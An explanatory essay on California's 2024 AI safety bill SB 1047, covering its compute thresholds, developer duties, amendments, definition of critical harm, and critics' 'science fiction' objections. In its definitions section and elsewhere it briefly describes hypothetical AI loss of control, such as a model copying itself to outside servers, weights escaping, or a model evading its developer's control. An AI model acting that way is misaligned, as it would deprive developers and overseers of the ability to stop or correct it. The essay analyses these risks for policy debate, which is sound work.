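# The "Science Fiction" Objection to California's SB 1047

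## The bill and the fight over it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required any company training a very expensive model to take reasonable care that the model did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm", its term for certain mass-casualty events and losses of $500 million or more.

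No AI model had caused such an event when the Legislature voted, and much of the opposition argued from that fact. Investors, startup accelerators, some academics and several members of Congress said that Wiener was legislating against hypothetical dangers, or against science fiction. This speculative-harm objection is that a law addresses dangers for which there is no adequate evidence. Whether it applies to SB 1047 depends a good deal on the bill's text, which changed several times in seven months.

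### Which models the bill covered

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which in the main case were models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, so the total number of operations roughly measures the size of the effort. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to reach 10^26. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, would need eleven or twelve days at that peak, and longer in practice. Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traces the computing threshold to President Biden's executive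 order on AI (*All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024).

A model had to meet both conditions to be covered. Developers would calculate the cost using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training, so once computing became cheap enough, the law would no longer cover new models trained with just over 10^26 operations. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the Legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became a developer with its own duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

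Wiener cited these numbers when critics said that the bill would crush startups. The numbers also helped opponents who called the bill's subject hypothetical, because they aimed the law at the next generation of models. Those opponents could quote a committee that supported the bill. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which approved the bill with no votes against it, described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024)).

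### What developers had to do

The duties applied throughout a model's life. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had already downloaded. When planning a shutdown, the developer also had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

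The company's other task before training was to write a safety and security protocol describing how it planned to test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later tampering, such as someone removing the safeguards, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The company would publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask to read the full version.

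Before releasing the model, the developer also had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records of its tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything other than training, evaluation and compliance with the law.

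From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General assessing the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The developer would also have 72 hours to report a "safety incident". This could be the theft or escape of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm, or the model acting on its own other than at a user's request. Each would count only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, whether or not that harm occurred.

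The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

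The bill also protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and set up planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

The bill was lighter regulation than some of the rhetoric suggested. No state official had to approve a model before release, and the company chose its own tests. Kohler reports that Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". But companies had to plan before training for a kind of disaster that no model had yet caused, and judge before release how likely their model was to contribute to one. A critic who thought nobody could make that forecast well was objecting to the core of the bill.

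### Author, sponsors and opponents

Senator Scott Wiener was the author of SB 1047, which in California means the legislator who carries the bill. Sponsors are the outside organisations that propose and back it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with AI. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill. The AI company Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, also gave it late and cautious support.

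The opponents came from several directions:

- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued that national-security risks such as biological weapons were a matter for the federal government.
- Google and Meta, which would also have come under the law, joined in predicting that it would hamper innovation by regulating how companies develop models instead of the harms that people do with them.
- The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it on behalf of industry.
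- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, both had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*.
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said that the shutdown requirement would scare people away from building on open models, whose weights anyone can download.
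- Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the bill more harmful than helpful.
- Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren and six other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom against it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).
- London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, shared the industry's worry about California's lead in AI.

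Some of these people had money at stake, and Kohler notes reports that Li was developing an AI startup. Their financial interests justify checking their arguments but not dismissing them. Anthropic also had money at stake.

### From outline to veto

The dates and votes from February 2024 onward come from a bill-tracking website's legislative history (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*).

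| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline, SB 294 |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it, 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, 11–3, with large amendments |
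| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amends the text |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

SB 294 was an "intent bill", which a legislator publishes to draw comment when it is too late in the year to pass anything. The outline already included safety testing, disclosure to the state, liability and CalCompute. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Senator Scott Wiener's office made the argument that critics would later attack. It wrote of "early signs" that future language models could lower the barriers to misusing biology and chemical weapons, and it urged lawmakers not to wait "until risks have already been realized". Arguing for SB 1047 itself, the office added that Congress was "paralyzed", so California had to act.

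Published counts of the last two votes disagree. For the Assembly, Ghaffary reported 41–9 for Bloomberg that evening, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49–15. The count to use is the one in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists 48 members in favour and 16 against by name. Forty-one is the smallest possible majority in the 80-seat chamber, so Bloomberg's figure may date from when the bill had enough votes but the roll was still open. The office's figures add up to the same 64 votes as the official ones, which suggests a difference over a single member. For the Senate, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, gave 29–9, one vote short of the 30–9 in the legislative history. These differences don't affect the outcome. The growth in Senate opposition, from one no vote in May to nine in August, is more significant.

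### What the August amendments changed

The bill was originally much stricter. The March 2024 version had no $100 million floor, and it also covered models that used less computing but could be expected to perform as well. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to determine before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to one. The developer certified that determination under penalty of perjury and sent it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model, under a long list of safeguards. The bill included the dollar floor by June, and committee amendments that month removed the exemption for developers who could rule out the danger.

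The mid-August amendments went further. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board. They also removed the perjury penalty and changed "certifications" of compliance to "statements". Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent. Developers now had to record their specific tests before release, instead of naming them before training.

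In the change most relevant to the speculative-harm objection, the August text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Earlier drafts had required protocols that gave reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law: what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. This concedes part of the critics' point. A company can show that it took sensible precautions against an uncertain danger much more easily than it can give assurance about the danger itself.

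Calvin worked for a sponsor and had an incentive to present the changes as generous, but his account of the main ones matches the enrolled bill. A few changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, and annual audits would start in 2026 rather than 2028, the date in the June draft. The amendments kept all four categories of critical harm but narrowed some of the wording. Overall, the August changes did a lot for critics who objected to the cost of compliance but very little for those who thought the harms were imaginary.

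Anthropic, which had proposed some of the amendments, said the following week that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs". OpenAI came out against the bill that week, and some safety advocates complained that Senator Scott Wiener had weakened it. In his veto message, Newsom faulted the bill for singling out models by cost and size. A year later the Legislature passed a narrower Wiener bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said it would make the largest companies disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents.

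### Four terms

People on both sides of the argument ran together several ideas that are worth keeping apart.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with an example of such a risk, quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies feared autonomous systems "potentially resulting in human extinction".

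A *catastrophic risk*, in general use, is a risk of very large but survivable loss. A cyberattack that knocks out part of the electric grid and does $500 million of damage would be a catastrophe in this sense. (SB 53 later gave the phrase a legal definition with thresholds of its own.)

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside the direction of its developer or user and they cannot readily stop it, as when a model copies itself to outside servers and keeps running there. The term describes how a harm comes about, whatever its size. The employees' letter connected loss of control with extinction, but one can happen without the other. For example, a system that escaped human control and stole $500 million would cause a catastrophe but not extinction.

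*Marginal risk* is the danger that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and public information. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe anyone can find in a library adds almost none. Calvin gave the contrasting example of a model that draws on obscure virology papers, with an expert's skill, to help someone assemble a biological weapon. An ordinary person could not have done that with the papers alone, and the resulting harm would have counted under the final bill.

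## What counted as a critical harm

Almost every duty in SB 1047, from testing to incident reports, depended on the phrase "critical harm". Courts could also act before a critical harm happened. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a judge ordering a developer to fix a glaring vulnerability before continuing to sell a model. The definition therefore applied mostly to events that had not happened yet, and if it had been vague, the charge that the bill was speculative would have been hard to answer. The definition is quite specific except for one clause.

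### The four categories

SB 1047's final text listed four kinds of critical harm. Each counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, "caused or materially enabled" it.

The weapons category applied when someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and caused "mass casualties". Property damage alone was not enough, so a radiological device that killed nobody but left a city centre needing a billion-dollar clean-up would not have qualified. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths were enough.

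The infrastructure category covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Critical infrastructure meant physical or virtual systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The model also had to conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for it, so a general lesson in network security would not count.

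A third category, with the same thresholds, covered models that act with limited human oversight and do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Last came the catch-all: "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to the rest of the list.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The definition took most of the year to reach this form. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve dated versions of the bill, from February to September. In the spring versions the main term was "hazardous capability", which the California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024 defined as the capability of a covered model "to be used to enable" any of the listed harms. "Critical harm" was already in the bill, but only as a cross-reference to the same list. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified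 the model to demonstrate it.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the bill around critical harm. The stated reason was consistency, since the bill had been switching between two terms that led to the same list. But the change also bears on the speculative-harm objection, because it let developers consider how likely a harm was. Under the April text, a developer could be exempt from the main duties only by ruling out the capability itself, however unlikely its use. After June the main question was whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the final text, testing would also take the developer's safeguards into account "as appropriate".

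Under the bill, developers still had to assess what a model was "reasonably capable" of before release, but this assessment became one step in judging a risk.

| | 16 April 2024 | Committee text, 18 June | 22 August and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | The same, if the model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" |
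| Catch-all | "Other threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | The same |
| Marginal risk | Harm must be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | No harm from "publicly accessible" information | No harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, from other software, or from events the developer did not materially enable |

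Some of these changes widened the definition. Under the April text, an attack that shut down hospitals and killed a thousand patients would have met the infrastructure test only if it also did $500 million of damage. Under the June text, the deaths would have been enough. By 22 August the California Legislature had narrowed the infrastructure category by requiring precise instructions, and the definition did not change again.

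### Two ways of writing marginal risk into law

SB 1047 had a marginal-risk test from early on. Without one, the law would have held developers responsible for dangers that exist regardless of what they do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary shows the test in the 20 March version, before the first committee vote.

In the spring version of the bill, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The test compared an imagined attacker who had the model with the same attacker, pursuing the same aim, without it. If the model only saved the attacker a few hours of research, the capability did not count. On 5 June the California Legislature changed the comparison so that the attacker without the model could still use covered models that had qualified for the exemption. That probably made little difference, because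 a model qualified only if the developer could give reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability.

The Assembly committee removed the test two weeks later because it might have excluded harms that a model caused on its own. The committee gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. It reasoned that the bill might not apply, since the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". A stabbing spree is an odd example for a bill about mass casualties, but the reasoning is sound. If the only question is whether someone could have done the harm another way, then a model that independently carries out an attack might also escape the definition if a human gang could have done the same. The committee reported that Wiener and the sponsors had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere.

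It therefore replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee called this imperfect for two reasons. AI developers would in effect inherit some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what their users post. The information online might also have come from another advanced AI model, so each model's answers could make it lawful for the next model to give the same ones.

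The final text dealt with most of the second problem. The information had to be available from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative", so a company could not defend itself by citing a rival's equally dangerous chatbot. It could still cite a cheaper AI model below the bill's thresholds. A web page quoting a covered model's answer would have been harder to decide. The successor law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), is stricter. It requires the information to be public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model.

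The final text also specified that "an ordinary person" had to be able to find the information. A commenter on *guide to sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed using human experts as the baseline instead, so that the law would worry only about things no expert can do. Some people can already write computer viruses, the commenter argued, so language models should be allowed to do it too. On that view, a model that gave everyone a professional hacker's skills would add no risk, because professional hackers exist. This seems wrong, since the number of people who can carry out an attack is a large part of the danger. The commenter also had some doubts, and suggested limiting the idea to cyber risks if it was too frightening for biology.

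The definition's last two exclusions concerned the model's role in the harm. The first applied to harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to do harm. For example, damage from a gang's hacking program would not count as a critical harm of the model if the program used it only to translate menus. The second excluded any harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

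*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document that appears to come from the bill's supporters, concludes that the definition "only includes marginal risks". It predicts that judges would often apply a "but-for" test of whether the attacker would have caused the harm anyway without the developer's actions. That prediction is reasonable, but the summary is imprecise (it leaves mass casualties out of the infrastructure category), and "materially enabled" could cover more than the test does. Help can be material even if it only speeds up an attack that would have succeeded anyway. The final bill therefore probably covered some harms that the spring test left out, especially where a model acts rather than just providing information. Critics could fairly complain that courts would have to work out the boundaries, but not that the bill treated facts anyone could find with a search engine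 as a catastrophe.

### How large is $500 million?

According to CalMatters' record of the hearing, Wiener told a committee that he wanted developers to look for risks of this size and to mitigate them, "not to eliminate them". Whether $500 million in damage sounds like science fiction depends on how much cyberattacks have already cost.

Two cyberattacks that did not depend on AI caused losses estimated at several times the bill's threshold. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, about twenty times the threshold. The shipping company Maersk alone estimated its losses at up to $300 million. In February 2024, two weeks after Wiener introduced SB 1047, criminals attacked Change Healthcare,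 which processes payments for a large share of American hospitals, pharmacies and doctors. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put its own costs at about $3 billion for that year, roughly six times the threshold.

So the scale of damage in the infrastructure category was familiar. Legislators did not have to imagine a new kind of disaster to believe in a $500 million cyberattack, and one had happened while the bill was before them. (How much of NotPetya's damage a California court would have counted is less clear, because the infrastructure had to matter to California.)

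This does not show that AI would cause such an attack, and both cases suggest that capable attackers could manage without it. The cost of past attacks also doesn't show what a covered model would have added, which is what mattered for the bill. In June 2024, the Assembly committee considered whether the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely". It also acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless". Supporters could cite past attacks as evidence of how large the harm might be, but they had to predict how much AI would contribute to it.

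### Three hard cases

Suppose a model gives someone facts about a pathogen that are in any microbiology textbook, such as how it spreads and which drugs treat it, and that person later kills many people with a biological weapon. The attack meets the casualty requirement of the weapons category, but an ordinary person could have found the same facts in a library. The public-information exclusion therefore applies, and the attack is not a critical harm. The result is the same under the spring test.

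The case becomes harder if the model also plans the work and corrects the person's mistakes. The assembled plan may not be public even if each fact in it is. Calvin wrote that expert synthesis of obscure papers would count, but the final text doesn't mention synthesis. A developer's lawyers would surely have argued that all of "the information" was already published. Calvin's reading seems better, because an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained the plan, but a court would still have had to adopt it.

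A gang might use a model to attack a hospital payment network like Change Healthcare's. A network that handles payments for much of the state would very likely count as critical infrastructure, but one clinic's billing system would not. The attack would also have to cause at least $500 million in damage, a term the bill did not define. Repair costs would surely count. Hospitals' lost income is less certain, and a fall in the owner's share price is more doubtful still. The Legislature settled that last point for SB 53. In its analysis of that bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that lost equity value is not damage to property.

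Whether the attack counts as a critical harm then depends on what the model did. It counts if the model found an unknown flaw in the network and wrote the commands to exploit it, but not if the model only improved the wording of the ransom note. The real attackers of Change Healthcare used stolen login details to get in through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second check beyond the password). If a gang had done the same and also consulted a chatbot, the chatbot's developer would have had a strong defence, because the gang would have succeeded without it.

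A model-assisted attack on a port that caused $300 million in damage, about what Maersk lost, and killed nobody would have fallen below the threshold for a critical harm. Two related attacks of that size could have qualified, because the final text allowed for a "series of cyberattacks". The threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

A developer could still face legal action over a $300 million loss. The $500 million figure set which risks developers had to guard against, not a minimum for penalties. If a company released a model without the required tests, and that violation caused $300 million of property damage, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty. The company might also have to report the incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of something worse. The bill kept every other legal duty in force, so the port's owners could still sue for negligence. Critics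 who imagined the bill was solely about the end of the world, and supporters who presented $500 million as a clear cutoff, both left this out.

### The catch-all

The catch-all gives critics their best argument from the text. Supporters could answer the charge of science fiction by pointing to the bill's list of concrete harms, but the list ended with a clause covering other, unnamed harms. Developers had to test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it is difficult to design a test for a harm the bill doesn't describe. The California Chamber of Commerce complained to the Assembly committee about "vague and impractical" requirements in general, and this clause is a fair example. The problem is worse because the bill's opening findings mentioned "novel threats to public safety and security" and a closing section required courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes.

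The drafters' answer has to be inferred mostly from their revisions. The clause covered "Other threats" in April, "Other grave threats" on 5 June, and "Other grave harms" in the committee's version. Each change narrowed the clause, the second because a threat may never lead to harm. The committee did not explain its change, though it explained many others at length.

The rest of the definition limited the catch-all clause. The harm had to be to public safety and security, which excluded most lost jobs and offensive chatbots. It had to be comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and a covered model had to cause or materially enable it. All the exclusions applied as well. Courts commonly read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before them. That would make it hard to apply the catch-all to a $300 million cyberattack, since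 doing so would make the $500 million threshold meaningless.

Such a clause had a sensible use, because any list of harms drawn up in 2024 would have had gaps. For example, a radiological device that contaminated a city centre without killing anyone would plainly be as grave as a $500 million cyberattack, but it would not meet the test for weapons.

These answers rebut the charge of speculation better than the charge of vagueness. The critics were right that the "comparable severity" clause had no evidence requirement, since severity is only a measure of how bad a harm would be. But developers owed only reasonable care, which does not require precautions against a danger that nobody can describe, so a company that failed to prevent a wholly unforeseen disaster would have had a good defence. Vagueness would still have been a problem, because companies would have had to pay lawyers to guess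 in advance which unnamed harms a court might think they should have foreseen.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, omitted the catch-all clause. The last catastrophic risk listed in the committee's analysis of the bill is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

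## What critics meant by "science fiction"

Most people who called SB 1047 science fiction did not say exactly what they meant. Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), dismissed the safety concerns behind the bill as "largely science fiction and theoretical" (*What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, 2024). After the veto, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded Google Brain, asked for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction" (*A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, 2024).

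The phrase could stand for at least five claims.

| Claim | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The harms cannot happen | A catastrophe would take a model that plans or invents for itself. Language models only recombine what people have written. | The bill guards against impossible events. |
| Nobody has evidence for them | A new law needs proof that a technology adds danger. Nobody has shown that AI adds any. | The Legislature should wait. |
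| Nobody can measure them | Developers would have to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. No accepted test exists. | Even a careful developer cannot comply. |
| The law should govern uses | A general-purpose tool is safe or dangerous only in a particular use. Its maker cannot foresee or control every use. | The law should target harmful applications and the people who misuse models. |
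| The supporters are ideologues | Fear of AI catastrophe came from a philosophical movement, not from the study of real systems. That movement paid for the bill and promoted it. | Legislators should discount the warnings. |

Answering one claim may not answer another. For example, proof that a model can help someone build a weapon would refute the claim that the harms cannot happen, but it would not help a developer who doesn't know which tests the law requires.

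### In public and on paper

Six weeks after Midha's remarks, a16z argued its case to Wiener in a fourteen-page letter dated 2 August 2024. It was a reply to Wiener (2024), who had written to the firm and Y Combinator to correct what he called false claims about the bill.

In a16z (2024), the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made seven main objections to the bill. He argued that its thresholds would catch startups, that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, that developers would face new civil liability, and that California's economy would suffer. He also argued that the bill was vague, imposed a burdensome shutdown requirement, and favoured closed models over open ones. He added that it interfered with interstate commerce, reached developers with no tie to California, and duplicated criminal laws against weapons of mass destruction and large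 cyberattacks.

He called these "serious harms" in the letter, and never called them science fiction or denied that they could happen. He put the bill's benefits to California at "essentially nil", but the main reason he gave was that other laws already prohibited many of the risks.

A lawyer's letter naturally concentrates on legal grounds, so the omission doesn't mean a16z had changed its mind. But the firm was able to make a long case against the bill without the speculative-harm objection. Parts of that case were weak. Ramaswamy warned that at least three existing models, probably including GPT-4, already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a covered model, and he was counting the computing used to train models from scratch.

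Two weeks later, the August amendments addressed several of these complaints, but the firm still opposed the bill. In September, two a16z partners signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), an open letter to Newsom led by the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia.

Y Combinator's formal case also differed from its chief executive's remarks. More than 140 AI companies signed its June letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. They objected to liability for other people's misuse, thresholds that would soon be out of date, the "kill switch" and vague wording. None of these objections was that the harms were imaginary. On liability, the signatories wrote that responsibility should rest with "those who abuse these tools", as quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024).

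When someone on social media posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it gives high priority to the risk of human extinction from AI.

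### "The harms cannot happen"

Few critics held this position consistently. Midha spoke of "entirely non-existent concerns", but in the same answer he called it only "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. He also accepted that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, using familiar methods such as targeted phishing. The bill's infrastructure category covered something close to this, and it did not require a new kind of attack.

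His colleague Martin Casado, a leading organiser of the opposition, gave a technical argument on Sriram Krishnan's podcast *SB 1047 passes the CA house* (2024). He said large models work by a kind of averaging over their training data, so they cannot design a novel poison. He cited Vijay Pande, a biologist and fellow partner at a16z, who had examined a supposedly new neurotoxin from an AI model and found that all of its components were already highly toxic, which meant anyone could have combined them to make something toxic.

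Casado then said that a much smaller model, trained on sensitive data for the purpose, could "for sure" create novel weapons. His point was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, which is a fair criticism of the bill's thresholds. But it assumes that AI can help create a catastrophic weapon, so if Casado was right, the danger was real and SB 1047 covered the wrong models. The bill's weapons category also did not require a weapon to be novel. An attacker might need help producing or spreading a known agent such as sarin or anthrax.

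Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated", because people mistake a model's ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence. He accepted that some AI projects, such as autonomous weapons, are dangerous. But he described the whole bill as a measure against rogue AI and asked why its safeguards should apply to an AI designed to write poetry. Nobody is likely to spend $100 million training a model only to write poetry. His argument applies to the category of models acting with limited human oversight, and hardly at all to people who misuse a model.

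Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for deep learning and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had the strongest scientific reputation of the critics. Casado said on Krishnan's podcast that LeCun considered the case for the bill "total nonsense". LeCun also signed the Berkeley-led letter, which makes the much more modest claim that the bill was not "grounded in evidence".

### The Bath study

In August 2024 eight trade and policy groups told Newsom that the harms in SB 1047 were "entirely theoretical". The letter came from NetChoice (2024), which represents internet companies, with the Chamber of Progress, the R Street Institute, TechFreedom and four others. They quoted the bill's weapons category and correctly said that nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. They also quoted new research as showing that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire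 new skills" and so pose no existential threat.

The quotation came from a press release about a study of "emergent abilities" by researchers at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. These are abilities that seem to appear in larger models although nobody trained the models for them. They worried some safety researchers because a developer might not foresee a dangerous one. The team asked whether in-context learning, the skill of picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, could explain these abilities when combined with memory and a good command of language. If so, larger models have not developed a new power of reasoning.

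The team concluded that it does. The first version of the paper, from 2023, reported more than 1,000 experiments on 18 models and 22 tasks. The largest models had 175 billion weights, the same number as GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly one three-hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, so the results provided little direct evidence about the models the bill would have covered.

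The study also did not test whether people could misuse a model. Someone who wants help with a pathogen tells the model what to do, and the researchers found that models follow instructions well. According to the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), larger models were likely to get better at following detailed prompts, which would make them more useful to such a person. The announcement also acknowledged that people can misuse the technology. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

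So NetChoice and its co-signers used the study to support a claim that its authors had not made. The study was more relevant to models acting on their own, because a model that cannot plan is unlikely to carry out a crime by itself. But the announcement predicted that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", and that prediction has not held up. A month later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through problems at length.

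The researchers may have contributed to the confusion. *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025), by Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the study's co-authors, listed California's AI safety law among the results of fears of an existential threat. He thought the law had been enacted. The bill's threshold for critical harm was far below extinction.

### "There is no evidence"

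The more careful critics said that nobody had shown AI to add to existing dangers, not that the harms were impossible. This was the most serious of the five claims. Casado (2024) stated it best, after the veto, in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He wrote that regulators already have decades of policy for computer systems and should depart from it only once they understand the marginal risks of AI.

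On the podcast, Casado compared AI with the early internet. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers. He said the worm gave policymakers an actual example of a new type of attack. They also had a general reason to expect more trouble, he said, because a country that relied heavily on networks became more vulnerable than its enemies. In his view, policymakers had neither an example of a new type of attack nor a general reason to expect one in the case of AI.

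Two of Casado's examples are good evidence that people overestimate the dangers of AI. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and many people called the model too dangerous to publish. Far more powerful models had since been in use for years, and Casado wrote that they had had minimal effect on security threats. Many people had also predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen a single meaningful case.

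But SB 1047 was mostly about models that did not exist yet, so evidence from old models mattered only if new ones would be similar. Casado expected them to be, arguing that progress in computer systems always levels off and that language models already seemed to be slowing down. This was a forecast, like the supporters' warnings, and it was wrong about capabilities.

He also used "marginal risk" more strictly than usual, to mean a new *class* of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that made an ordinary cyberattack ten times cheaper would add a great deal of marginal risk in the usual sense, but it might not count for Casado, because the type of attack is old. Krishnan proposed a similarly hard test, which was whether a model could do something that a college student with Google could not. A model could fail that test and still save an attacker months of work.

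SB 1047 also had a marginal-risk test, so Casado and Wiener agreed that the added danger was what mattered but disagreed about who should establish it and when. Casado wanted researchers to establish it before the Legislature acted, while the bill would have made each company look for it before releasing a model. The bill's approach has a practical advantage, because outsiders can't study a model that only its developer can use. Casado conceded on Krishnan's podcast that research might not catch up in time, and said that in that case he would begin by regulating applications such as deepfakes.

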